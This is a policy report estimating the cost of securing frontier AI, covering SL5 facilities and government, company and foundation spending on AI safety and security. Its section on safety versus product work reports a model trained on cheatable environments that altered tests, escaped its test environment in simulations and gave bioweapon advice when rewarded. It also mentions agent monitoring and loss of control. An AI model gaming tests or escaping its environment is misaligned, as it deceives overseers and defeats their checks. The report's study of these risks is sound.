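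Model weights are easier to defend than technical know-how because they are so large. A cap on outgoing data that delays the theft of a 2-terabyte file by six months won't stop an employee from describing an idea in conversation. A company can also keep its weights in a few guarded places, but many engineers need the know-how to do their jobs, and outsiders can sometimes work out a technique from the finished model's behavior. The experts considered human intelligence (the recruitment or manipulation of people) the most important threat. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords.

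The main defense is compartmentalization, in which each person sees only the parts of the work they need. The five "insight security levels" apply it more strictly at each step. The first two add little to ordinary good practice. At the third, a company formally classifies information and runs programs to detect insider threats. The top two would reshape how a company works. AI tools complicate compartmentalization because a coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may reveal one team's secrets to another.

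Whether stolen weights or stolen know-how is worth more depends on the thief. Anyone with enough chips can use the weights immediately. Know-how can improve every later model, but only for someone who also has the data and engineers to build one. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are a year behind needs almost three times as much computing power for the same result. But some techniques lose their value within weeks, so protecting every idea at the highest security level would waste money. A company could reasonably choose a high security level for its weights and a lower one for most of its know-how.

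### Nevo's plan for a national sprint

*America's Superintelligence Project* judged that leading AI companies were far from ready for high-priority attacks by states. In an essay for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Nevo proposes that the US government help the companies prepare through a national "sprint" toward SL5 over two to three years. The White House's National Security Council and Office of Science and Technology Policy would coordinate the work.

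| Area | Main agencies | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Software | NSA, CISA, DARPA | Audit the code that AI companies rely on, and develop ways to rewrite weak parts and prove that software is secure |
| Hardware | National Science Foundation, DARPA, Commerce Department | Fund tamper-resistant AI hardware, map suppliers and reduce reliance on risky ones |
| Staff | CISA, Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, CAISI | Develop screening and guidelines for access |
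| Facilities | CAISI, Defense Department, Energy Department | Study feasibility, build pilots, then build full-scale sites |
| Testing | NSA, Cyber Command, CIA | Attack the defenses every three months, as a foreign state would |

Intelligence agencies would also warn companies about specific threats.

The facilities would be built in stages, starting with small pilot sites that would run finished models but not train new ones from scratch. In an emergency, the pilot sites could also house a model whose developers discovered it was dangerous only after training it. The government would own the full-scale sites, and private partners would help run them, as they do at the Energy Department's national laboratories. Nevo expects the full-scale sites to cost tens of billions of dollars.

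The sprint is meant to make SL5 available, whether or not anyone adopts it immediately. Nevo argues that this would not in itself slow AI development, because companies or agencies could adopt the most burdensome measures later, if models became important enough to national security. The argument works well for software tools and research, but less well for buildings, which someone must fund years before knowing whether they are needed. It is also unclear whether the full-scale sites would be ready within two to three years, since construction would begin only after successful pilots.

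### What security would add to the cost of a site

Nevo's "tens of billions" appears to be the only published price for SL5 facilities. It doesn't isolate the cost of security, because it seems to cover entire data centers, including computers and power supplies that an ordinary site needs too. The essay gives no number of sites and no prices for the pilots, the research or the staff screening. Thiergart and colleagues don't price any of their 43 controls, and RAND's benchmarks for the five levels list measures without costs.

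A few other figures are indirectly useful. New America mentions a $2.3 billion investment in a 144-megawatt AI data center in Indonesia, or about $16 million per megawatt. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt US data center more than $500 million over its lifetime, or more than 5 percent of its total value.

These allow a rough calculation for a site that draws one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts). At the Indonesian price, the site would cost $16 billion. It is unclear whether that price includes chips, so the calculation below assumes that it doesn't, and that chips and network equipment cost another $34 billion, for a total of $50 billion. The percentages are guesses about how much SL5 would add to the cost of each part.

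| Added cost of SL5 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, power and cooling ($16 billion) | 5%: $0.8 billion | 20%: $3.2 billion | 50%: $8.0 billion |
| Chips and network equipment ($34 billion) | 1%: $0.34 billion | 3%: $1.02 billion | 10%: $3.4 billion |
| Encryption devices, inspections and testing | $0.1 billion | $0.3 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Total | $1.24 billion | $4.52 billion | $12.4 billion |
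| Share of $50 billion | 2.5% | 9% | 25% |

The high total is ten times the low one because there is so little evidence. The building accounts for about two thirds of the added cost in every column, so a builder's quote for a shielded data hall would narrow the range more than any other number. A company could reduce the cost by applying SL5 only to the part of the site that handles its most sensitive models.

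The site would also have to pay its security staff. If it needed 500 guards, investigators and security engineers at $300,000 each, they would cost $150 million a year, or 0.3 percent of the capital cost.

Scaled up to one gigawatt, the Carnegie Endowment figure implies that each year of delay could cost more than $5 billion, which is above the middle estimate for all the added construction and equipment. This is a good reason to settle the security design before building starts. IAPS also finds that including security from the outset is simpler and more cost-effective than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option. Companies are building quickly, so each year without a standard leaves more sites that would need to be rebuilt or replaced.

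### Slower research

Lost research time could cost a company more than shielding and guards would. Researchers in an SL5 facility would work without phones, wireless devices or video calls, and would have to wait for approval before running new code on the weights. If a company spends $10 billion a year on research and these rules slow that research by 10 percent, it loses the equivalent of $1 billion a year. After five years, the total loss of $5 billion exceeds the middle estimate in the table.

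The security measures would most disrupt training a model across several sites. Enclaves in different places can't connect directly by network, so staff would have to carry large amounts of data between them on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make such training infeasible. They speculate that some kinds of training could work with one exchange a day.

Experts disagree about how much of this burden is necessary. Some of the people RAND interviewed insisted that model weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others said such a cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. They disagreed just as strongly about caps on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and others considered both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

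Better tools can reduce the trade-off between security and access. A researcher who works through a restricted interface can study a model without being able to copy it, so more people can safely have access. The SL5 draft also lets AI systems write and run experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves, without a full human review of the code.

### Whether any system in daily use could hold out

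Even after all this spending, a leading state might still get in. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve at the time and thought standard products and practices could not protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Nevo later argued that no existing facility can make full use of a leading AI model while also defending it against such an attacker. RAND's interviewees disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation.

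Past breaches give reason for pessimism about keeping state attackers out, but they can't settle the question. Attackers have breached US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear program despite heavy investment in security by both. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders therefore can't work out how often such attacks fail.

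Thiergart and colleagues avoid part of the problem because their main case is a company whose AI systems do internal research, so the network doesn't have to serve customers. A public chatbot is much harder to defend. A service that writes a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, sends out 4 terabytes of text, twice the size of the weights in the earlier example. A cap loose enough for that service would no longer prevent theft by itself. RAND recommended developing hardware that could answer outside requests without exposing the weights, but a company that sells access to its best model today has to rely on its other defenses.

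Partial protection may still be worth buying. The leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but only a handful of the kind that calls for SL5. Slowing a thief down also helps, because weights that take two years to steal will probably be out of date by then. Whether it is worth paying to move from SL4 to SL5 depends mostly on whether the model would be among the few targets that a leading state wants most.

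## How much do governments spend?

Published government budgets contain little money for protecting AI systems themselves. In the United States, Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30, 2026. In October 2026, Britain announced a package of about £600 million ($800 million), presented largely as security spending, but only £120 million goes to the institute that tests AI models. Most of the rest pays for defenses against disease and ordinary cyberattacks, or supports British AI companies and researchers. Classified budgets may contain much more, so nobody outside government can calculate the total.

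### CAISI's budget

For fiscal 2026, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes a statement accompanying the law, in which lawmakers said that "up to" $10 million of this was for expanding the work through CAISI. Because $10 million was a maximum, NIST could have given CAISI less and still complied.

CAISI probably had more to spend than its $10 million appropriation. The Institute for Progress (IFP) puts CAISI's operating budget at about $15 million, which IFP considers far too little for the agency's tasks. The extra $5 million is half of a $10 million loan for fiscal 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends federal agencies money for technology projects. If nothing replaces the loan, CAISI's budget would fall by a third in 2027 even if its appropriation stayed the same.

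The President's request for fiscal 2027 would raise CAISI's budget to $27 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), a set of slides from June, shows an increase from $11 million to $28 million. The two figures probably differ because the slides seem to include $0.9 million in routine adjustments to NIST's AI budget in CAISI's total.

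Of the roughly $16 million in new money, $11 million would help CAISI test American and foreign AI systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. The other $5 million would go toward researching frontier models, publishing the results, and promoting AI that protects "free speech and American values". The administration also wants the expansion to speed up AI innovation and the worldwide adoption of American AI. Some of the $27 million would therefore serve trade or political goals, so counting all of it as protection would somewhat overstate the total.

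The same request would cut NIST as a whole by 54 percent, from $1,847 million to $854 million. Two-thirds of that cut comes from dropping one-time projects that individual members of Congress had added, so it looks more drastic than it is. But NIST would also lose $28 million for quantum technology and $19 million for biotechnology, while gaining $17 million for AI. Better measurement in biotechnology may help with resilience, for example by making it easier to recognize dangerous DNA sequences. If so, the biotechnology cut would offset some of the protection gained from the AI funding.

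### What Congress has done about 2027

In June 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously approved the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would give CAISI a permanent basis in law. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032, or $120 million in total. This is $7 million a year less than the President requested, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

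The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the amount insufficient. He proposed an amendment for $100 million a year but withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte acknowledged that no one could yet know how much money CAISI needs. The committee's chair, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure and promised to settle on one later.

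The center's budget would also be hard to divide between security and safety, because the bill gives it both kinds of work and the same specialists might do both in one week. It would work on defenses against model tampering, model extraction and attacks through suppliers, which are security problems. It would also test whether models could help someone make biological or nuclear weapons, which is a safety problem.

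Congress has not settled the fiscal 2027 appropriation. The House Appropriations Committee sent its spending bill, *H.R. 8845* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), to the full House in May. According to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*, the bill includes $725 million for NIST's main research account, excluding community projects. That is close to the President's request. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on November 12. Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for all of NIST, about $250 million more than the request. Neither figure determines CAISI's funding, because lawmakers usually specify that in the documents that accompany a bill.

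A temporary law keeps agencies running until December 11, 2026, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The law covers 72 days of the fiscal year. If CAISI receives money at last year's maximum rate, it has about $2 million for that period. Hiring dozens of new staff on that basis would be risky, even if Congress eventually grants the full $27 million.

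NIST's leaders have some freedom to add to these amounts. IFP estimates that they can move roughly 70 percent of the main research account between purposes. They could increase CAISI's funding without waiting for Congress, but the money would have to come from other NIST laboratories.

### Research on trustworthy AI

Federal agencies' non-defense AI research came to about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, more than 300 times CAISI's $10 million in funding. Much of that research is meant to make AI more capable or to apply it to other sciences, but some of it is safety research that is not labeled as such.

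In *Trust Issues*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) tried to measure this share at the National Science Foundation (NSF). FAS analysts ran a broad keyword search of the grants that NSF's computer science directorate awarded between fiscal 2018 and 2022, which produced about 1,000 grants a year. They drew a random sample of 100 from each year, read the titles and abstracts, discarded grants that weren't about AI, and sorted the rest by their main purpose.

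The analysts estimated that 10 to 15 percent of the AI funding went to four areas of "trustworthy AI". Robustness and safety received about 6 percent, and interpretability and fairness received about 2 percent each. Privacy research grew from less than 1 percent to around 5 or 6 percent. When the analysts included grants that were only partly about trustworthiness, the total was 18 percent. The combined share showed no clear trend over the five years.

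The foundation was spending nearly $800 million a year on AI at the time. If the same shares held across all its departments, trustworthy AI received $80 million to $120 million a year, including about $48 million for robustness and safety. Programs dedicated to trustworthy AI accounted for only about $20 million a year, so a search of program titles would have missed most of the relevant research.

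FAS stresses that these estimates are rough. If 60 of the 100 grants in a year's sample were about AI, a 12 percent share would be only about seven grants of average size, and one unusually large grant could noticeably change the result. Abstracts also describe planned research, which may differ from what researchers end up doing. The robustness category included work on making an image classifier reliable in unfamiliar conditions, which may have little to do with the risks of today's AI agents.

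The period also ended before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so these shares may not describe current grants. The foundation's future budget is also uncertain. The President requested $4.0 billion for fiscal 2027, less than half of the 2026 amount, while the Senate committee proposed $8.8 billion. At a July hearing, lawmakers also asked about nearly $1 billion in grants that the foundation had held up, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026).

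### Military and energy programs

DARPA funds work that clearly counts as AI security, such as its SABER program, which builds teams that attack military AI systems the way an enemy would. Its AI Cyber Challenge rewarded teams for using AI to find and repair flaws in ordinary software, so it belongs under general cyber defense.

An American total that leaves out military research could be far too low. IFP compares $84 million to the cost of a medium-sized DARPA project, so a single project of that size on AI security would cost more than eight times CAISI's 2026 appropriation. The Energy Department also contributes through national laboratories with expertise in nuclear weapons. IFP expects the Energy Department or the Department of Homeland Security to help CAISI develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, so part of the cost would appear in those departments' budgets.

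The largest American figure is the $5 billion that the White House pledged in July 2026 for the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Kovac reports that the money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies and pay for research awards, funding opportunities, scientific datasets and facilities. The White House has not identified a share for security. Some of the money must go to security in practice, because a government computing center needs guards and network defenses, but nobody has published the amount.

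The $5 billion is also not all new money, because agencies will provide it from their own budgets while total federal spending on science declines. A university could win a Genesis award and lose another grant. In a count of protective spending, the amount going to security is best recorded as "unknown", but even 1 percent would be $50 million, five times CAISI's appropriation.

### Britain's October 2026 package

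Britain announced its package on October 24, four days before the annual Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the protective items, and Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) lists the rest. The items add up to £621 million, slightly more than the rounded total in the news. The table groups the items by what they protect.

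| Item | Amount | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | £120 million | Safety, with some security |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Resilience |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | General cyber defense |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | General cyber defense |
| Investment in British AI companies | £60 million | Industry |
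| AI research and procurement contracts | £60 million | Industry and research |
| Local AI work led by regional mayors | £30 million | Industry |
| Research on AI's economic impact | £23 million | Policy research |
| Chip design academy | £18 million | Industry |
| Prize for AI solutions to public problems | £15 million | Public services |
| Total | £621 million | |

About two-thirds of the package, £415 million, is for protection in a broad sense. But only the £120 million for AISI, 19 percent of the total, is mainly for making AI systems safer or more secure. None of the items is specifically for guarding model weights or data centers. One reason may be that private companies run most large AI systems, and the government may expect those companies to pay for their own security.

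AISI will use its money to test new systems, study their risks and develop technical standards. Some of this is security work, such as looking for jailbreaks, but the Treasury doesn't say how much. It also doesn't say how many years the £120 million covers. If it covers four years, AISI's budget would rise by £30 million (about $40 million) a year, and the increase alone would be four times CAISI's 2026 appropriation.

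The package probably combines several years of spending. The Treasury promises £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs, while Reuters lists £23 million for research on AI's economic impact. If these are the same item, the £23 million covers more than two years. An analyst could also count preparing workers for AI as a form of resilience, which would raise the protective total to £438 million.

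Most of the biosecurity money would fund the use of AI against disease. It includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for monitoring biological threats and developing treatments and other countermeasures. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will first work on detecting threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. These defenses would help against both natural outbreaks and viruses designed with AI, but they would not stop a model from giving dangerous advice.

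The Cabinet Office describes the lab as having "up to £300mn" in backing, which is three times the public money. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing, model credits and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The Treasury describes all £200 million as credits. Since the companies aren't giving the government cash, a count of public spending should leave out their contributions.

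The two cyber programs would use AI to protect ordinary computers. The National Cyber Shield is meant to improve British defenses with AI agents, and £25 million of its £60 million will go to companies and researchers through a challenge fund. The vulnerability center will search for weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Britain has classed data centers as critical infrastructure since 2024, so some AI facilities may benefit, but much of the center's work will presumably focus on hospitals, banks and power companies.

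### Smaller British programs

The British program closest to AI security in the narrow sense is much smaller. The government launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024 with an initial £8 million, according to TechRadar's *UK invites allies to combat the 'new AI arms race'*. The lab includes universities, companies, government departments and intelligence agencies. The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* describes the lab's mission as reducing risks "to and from AI", so some of the £8 million may go to defending other systems from AI.

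AISI also funds outside researchers. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million program with grants of up to £200,000, enough for at least 25 projects. The institute's Alignment Project is a separate research fund. Adding such funds to AISI's own budget risks counting the same money twice, once when the institute receives it and again when it awards the grants.

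In April 2026, the UK Government (2026) announced another £90 million over three years (£30 million a year) for cyber resilience, partly for small and medium-sized businesses. The money is for protection against cyberattacks, whether or not they involve AI. The announcement predates the October package, so the £621 million should not include this funding.

Britain spends a far larger share of its government budget on testing AI than the United States does. Before the October package, IFP calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's share, more than 50 times CAISI's operating budget. The comparison shows how differently the two governments prioritize this work, but the absolute amounts are a better guide to what each institute can do, because the cost of testing a model doesn't depend on the size of the country.

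### Other countries

Official figures elsewhere are fewer and often older. In 2024, Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its AI Safety Institute, or C$10 million a year. This was about 2 percent of a C$2.4 billion package that mostly paid for computing power and the adoption of AI. Singapore set up its Digital Trust Centre in 2022 with S$50 million and made it the country's AI safety institute two years later. The original grant also covered privacy technology, so not all of it was for AI safety.

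Other governments organize this work in ways that make its funding hard to separate out. The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission, and much of its work is enforcing the AI Act, the union's main law on AI. Japan placed its AI safety institute inside an existing technology agency. China formed its counterpart in 2025 as a network of universities and research institutes that already had their own funding. A missing figure for these places therefore does not mean they spend nothing.

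### The public ledger

The next table groups the main figures by aim and funding status. The amounts cover different periods and include proposals that may never become law, so they don't add up to a meaningful total.

| Aim | Program | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | CAISI, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Appropriated |
| Security and safety | Technology Modernization Fund loan, fiscal 2025 and 2026 | $10 million | Loan |
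| Security and safety | CAISI, fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Requested |
| Security and safety | AI Security and Innovation Act, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20 million a year | Authorization approved by a committee |
| Security and safety | AISI | £120 million | Announced |
| Security and safety | Laboratory for AI Security Research | £8 million | Announced in 2024 |
| Safety | Canada's AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | Announced in 2024 |
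| Mainly safety | NSF grants for trustworthy AI, fiscal 2018 to 2022 | $80 million to $120 million a year | Estimate of grants awarded |
| Resilience | British biosecurity initiative | £165 million | Announced |
| General cyber defense | National Cyber Shield and vulnerability center | £130 million | Announced |
| General cyber defense | British cyber resilience programs | £90 million over three years | Announced |
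| Not separated | NIST's other AI work, fiscal 2026 | About $45 million | Appropriated |
| Not separated | Genesis Mission | $5 billion | Pledged |

No row covers spending on security alone. The amounts tend to be larger for items less closely tied to protecting AI systems. For example, the resilience and cyber defense items in Britain's October package total £295 million, about two and a half times the amount for AISI.

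### What nobody can count from public documents

Classified spending is probably the largest omission from the public figures. Intelligence agencies and armed forces use AI and have strong reasons to protect it, but they don't publish detailed budgets. The United States publishes its total intelligence budget each year but keeps nearly all of the breakdown secret. Some classified work may also protect private companies, for example when an agency warns a developer about a foreign spy. The public figures are therefore not enough to conclude that the American government spends less on AI security than the British one.

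Many open programs don't separate AI from their other work. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, for example, enforces export controls on advanced AI chips as well as other goods. Congress gave it $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights*, and the committee has proposed $414 million for 2027. Some analysts would count part of this as AI security because the controls keep powerful chips away from hostile states. Others would exclude all of it because restricting a rival's chips doesn't make any existing AI system harder to attack. Even if analysts agreed to count part of the budget, there is no published breakdown from which to determine the amount.

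Agencies also buy protection as part of larger purchases. If a national laboratory orders a $500 million AI computer and 4 percent of the price pays for locked rooms, monitoring and secure hardware, it spends $20 million on security. This would be twice CAISI's appropriation, but the budget would list only the computer. Budgets also don't identify security spending when an agency lends CAISI an expert and keeps paying the expert's salary.

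Better reporting could close some of these gaps at little cost. The AI Security and Innovation Act would require the Commerce Secretary to give Congress CAISI's budget every year, along with its goals and any staff shortages. That would settle whether CAISI has $10 million, $11 million or $15 million, but it wouldn't reveal what DARPA, the Energy Department or the intelligence agencies spend. A fuller count would require each agency to report its AI security spending separately, using a common definition.

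## How much do AI companies and foundations spend?

AI companies probably spend more on protecting their systems than foundations do, but none of the leading developers appears to publish a total. Figures from Anthropic suggest that computing power for its safety work costs between $670 million and $1 billion a year. Foundations give roughly $200 million a year to research on AI safety and security, and very little of that goes to studying how AI will change cyberattacks.

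### What companies disclose

Audited accounts are the most reliable source, but their categories have little to do with protection. In October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates from the filing's financial statements that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of the company's spending on computing power in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 62 percent and then at least 73 percent, went to research, model development, the company's own use of its models, and free users. It includes an unspecified amount of safety research. Anthropic says in the filing that it plans its computing "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

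Anthropic's own estimate is the only figure for the share of its research and development computing that goes to safety. Safety work took about 6 percent between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research took twice as much. The estimate covers a single week and relies on staff labeling the work as best they could. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes three things the public should be able to track, including how companies divide their computing power.

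The filing and the estimate together give a rough figure for Anthropic's spending on safety computing. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, a rate of about $22 billion a year. If half to three-quarters of that went to research and development, 6 percent of the research and development share would be $670 million to $1 billion a year, or $13 million to $19 million a week. Anthropic may therefore spend more on safety computing in a week than Congress gave CAISI for all of fiscal 2026.

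This leaves out salaries. Anthropic also cautions that safety research tends to need less computing power than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Safety could therefore take up much more than 6 percent of researchers' time. It is unclear whether the 6 percent includes monitoring Anthropic's own AI agents. In August, one monitoring system checked more than a billion agent decisions before the agents acted, and blocked about one in 47,000. Another flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them.

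OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, made public through the press, show costs of $34 billion, almost half of it paid to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. That implies about $17 billion for 2025, which fits the accounts. Neither figure gives a separate amount for safety.

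In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI that is smarter than people. The pledge did not cover computing power it added later. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity roughly tripled each year between 2023 and 2025, so after two years, 20 percent of the original amount would have been about 2 percent of the new total.

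The next table sorts the main figures by how well the evidence supports them.

| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total costs, 2025 | $34 billion | Audited accounts, as the press reported them |
| Anthropic's computing not for paying customers, 2025 | At least 62% | Gan's calculation from the filing |
| The same, first half of 2026 | At least 73% | Gan's calculation from the filing |
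| Safety share of Anthropic's research computing | About 6% | Company estimate for one week |
| OpenAI's spending on computing, 2026 | $50 billion | Testimony about planned spending |
| Research share of OpenAI's computing, 2024 | About 75% | Outside estimate |
| Research share of OpenAI's computing, 2025 | About 50% | Outside estimate |
| Cost of Anthropic's safety computing | $670 million to $1 billion a year | Rough calculation above |

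Outsiders have also tried to infer companies' priorities from what they publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compares companies by how many safety papers they publish. This method works even for companies that disclose no budgets, but it counts a paper that took two people a month the same as one that used thousands of chips. It also misses most security work, since a company has good reason not to publish the details of its defenses.

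Companies' safety frameworks and public commitments generally describe measures but not their cost. For example, Anthropic lists programs that pay outsiders for finding security flaws or ways around its misuse filters. Readers can confirm that such a program exists, but not whether it pays out $100,000 or $10 million a year.

### Why safety and product work are hard to tell apart

Even a company that wanted to publish a safety budget would have trouble calculating it, because much safety work also improves the product.

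Reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results, is a good example. Each task has an environment, the software that the model works in and that scores what it does. If the scoring has a flaw, the model may learn to cheat, perhaps by altering a test so that broken code passes. Customers who pay for working code don't want such a model, and neither do safety researchers, who worry that the habit will spread to more dangerous situations.

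Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company froze changes for about a month to the environments it used to train its main models, rebuilt the underlying software, and flagged problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. To see what happens without such checks, researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment, and it gave advice on making biological weapons when the program grading it would reward this. The repairs were therefore safety work, but they probably also gave customers a better coding assistant, so their cost could reasonably be counted as spending on either safety or product development.

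Some safety costs also look like ordinary training costs. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on one model after noticing signs of cheating. The discarded computing power was a safety cost, but the company's accounts would presumably record it as model development.

The cost of misuse filters probably falls outside the research total behind the 6 percent figure, because filters run on every request and their cost rises with sales. In early 2026, Anthropic was spending at a rate of up to about $6 billion a year on computing for paying customers. If filters accounted for 3 percent of that, they would cost $180 million a year. A safety researcher would call this protective spending, though a finance director might call it a cost of production because the company might be unable to sell its most capable models without filters.

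A company's accounts may not show when it moves existing staff to security work. In April, Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Most teams had finished by early summer. The engineers' pay presumably stayed the same, so the main sacrifice was delayed product features. Some of the reliability work would have been worth doing for commercial reasons alone.

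Better records would help. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log the hours, chip type, model, and purpose of every job its chips run, sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and publish the shares. They don't trust the basic version to catch a company that is trying to cheat, but they think extra auditing could reduce the error to about 6 percent. That may be accurate enough to check whether a company has halved its capability research, but the method would be a poor way to measure a safety share that is itself only about 6 percent.

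### Should customers or capability research give up computing power?

Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), so it doesn't seem to be short of cash. But it orders most of its computing power years in advance, and demand has exceeded supply. In the short term, using more computing power for safety therefore leaves less for other work. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to work out whether to take it from customers or from capability research (making models more powerful).

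In the model, a single company starts with 50 percent of its computing power in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. Over 18 months, its AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the top human experts. If these shares don't change, people have a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI during that transition. The 18-month and 75 percent figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A regulator can shift computing power to safety, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5 percent of the value they would have received during the period and no advance in capability arrives more than 12 months late.

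Gan assumes diminishing returns almost everywhere. Half of all safety learning happens without any dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of computing power. Tripling that share from 5 to 15 percent speeds up learning by only a little over a third. The value customers get also grows with the square root of their share. If their share falls from 45 to 35.2 percent, they lose 22 percent of their computing power but only about 11.5 percent of its value.

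That cut would raise safety's share to 14.8 percent, and in the model it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Concentrating the safety research early in the period lowers the chance to 51 percent for the same loss to customers. Early research helps against every later danger, and customers lose less from it because the company still has fewer chips and weaker models.

If the computing power came from capability research instead, halving that research's share would slow progress to about 71 percent of its normal pace at first, and the company would finish 4.1 months late. Safety researchers would have more time to prepare for each new level of capability, but people would live with the dangers of each level for longer. Customers would also wait longer for better models and for the chips that become available once capability research is finished.

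Which source would mean a smaller loss therefore depends on how many of those chips customers could use. If customers would end up with more than 63.5 percent of all computing power, the break-even share, finishing late would hurt them a lot, so they should give up some computing now. If they would end up with less, capability research should contribute as well.

The general rule does not apply if capability research starts with more than 64 percent of computing power. Cutting research then causes so little delay that it is the better source of extra computing for safety, whatever happens afterward. Gan notes that Anthropic's share for early 2026 is 73 percent, and concludes from those accounts that extra safety computing should come from capability research. But the 73 percent includes computing for free users and the company's internal use. If these took 10 percentage points, research would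 have 63 percent and the general rule would apply again.

The result is even more sensitive to how Gan values services to customers. Replacing the square root with a fourth root, so that customers value extra computing less, moves the break-even point from 63.5 to 240 percent. Customers can't have more than 100 percent of the computing power, so with the fourth root, research should always contribute. Nobody knows which curve is right, though Gan cites evidence on short-run demand that favors the fourth root.

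The risk figures are assumptions, so the fall from 75 to 51 percent is not evidence of what more safety research would achieve. The break-even point is more useful, because it stays the same whether the starting risk is 75 percent or 5 percent. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could still use the break-even point to decide who should give up computing power.

Gan's model also shows why the blurred line between safety and product work matters. If the regulator has to fix the shares before knowing how well safety research works, this adds at most 0.15 percentage points to the risk, as long as safety research doesn't also make models more capable. If it might, the increase can reach 5.9 points. An auditor may therefore learn more by checking how safety projects affect capability than by measuring how productive they are.

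### What foundations give

Foundations paid for much of the early research on AI safety. Most of their published figures are totals over several years, which makes yearly comparisons difficult. The amounts in the table come from *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), a white paper by the Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit, and CeSIA, a French center for AI safety. For programs with a fixed length, the yearly figure is the total divided by the number of years.

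| Funder or program | Amount | Per year | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $330 million by 2023 | Not given | AI risk |
| Coefficient Giving's 2025 open call | About $40 million expected | Not given | Technical AI safety |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $204 million by June 2026 | Over $50 million in 2025 | AI risk |
| Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 | $125 million over five years | $25 million | Making AI benefit society |
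| Hewlett Foundation's Cyber Initiative | $160 million, 2014 to 2023 | $16 million | Cybersecurity, now ended |
| Hewlett Foundation's new initiative | $100 million over five years | $20 million | Technology and security, including AI |
| Craig Newmark Philanthropies | $100 million pledged in 2022 | Not given | Cyber defense |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million in 2023 | Not given | AI safety and security |

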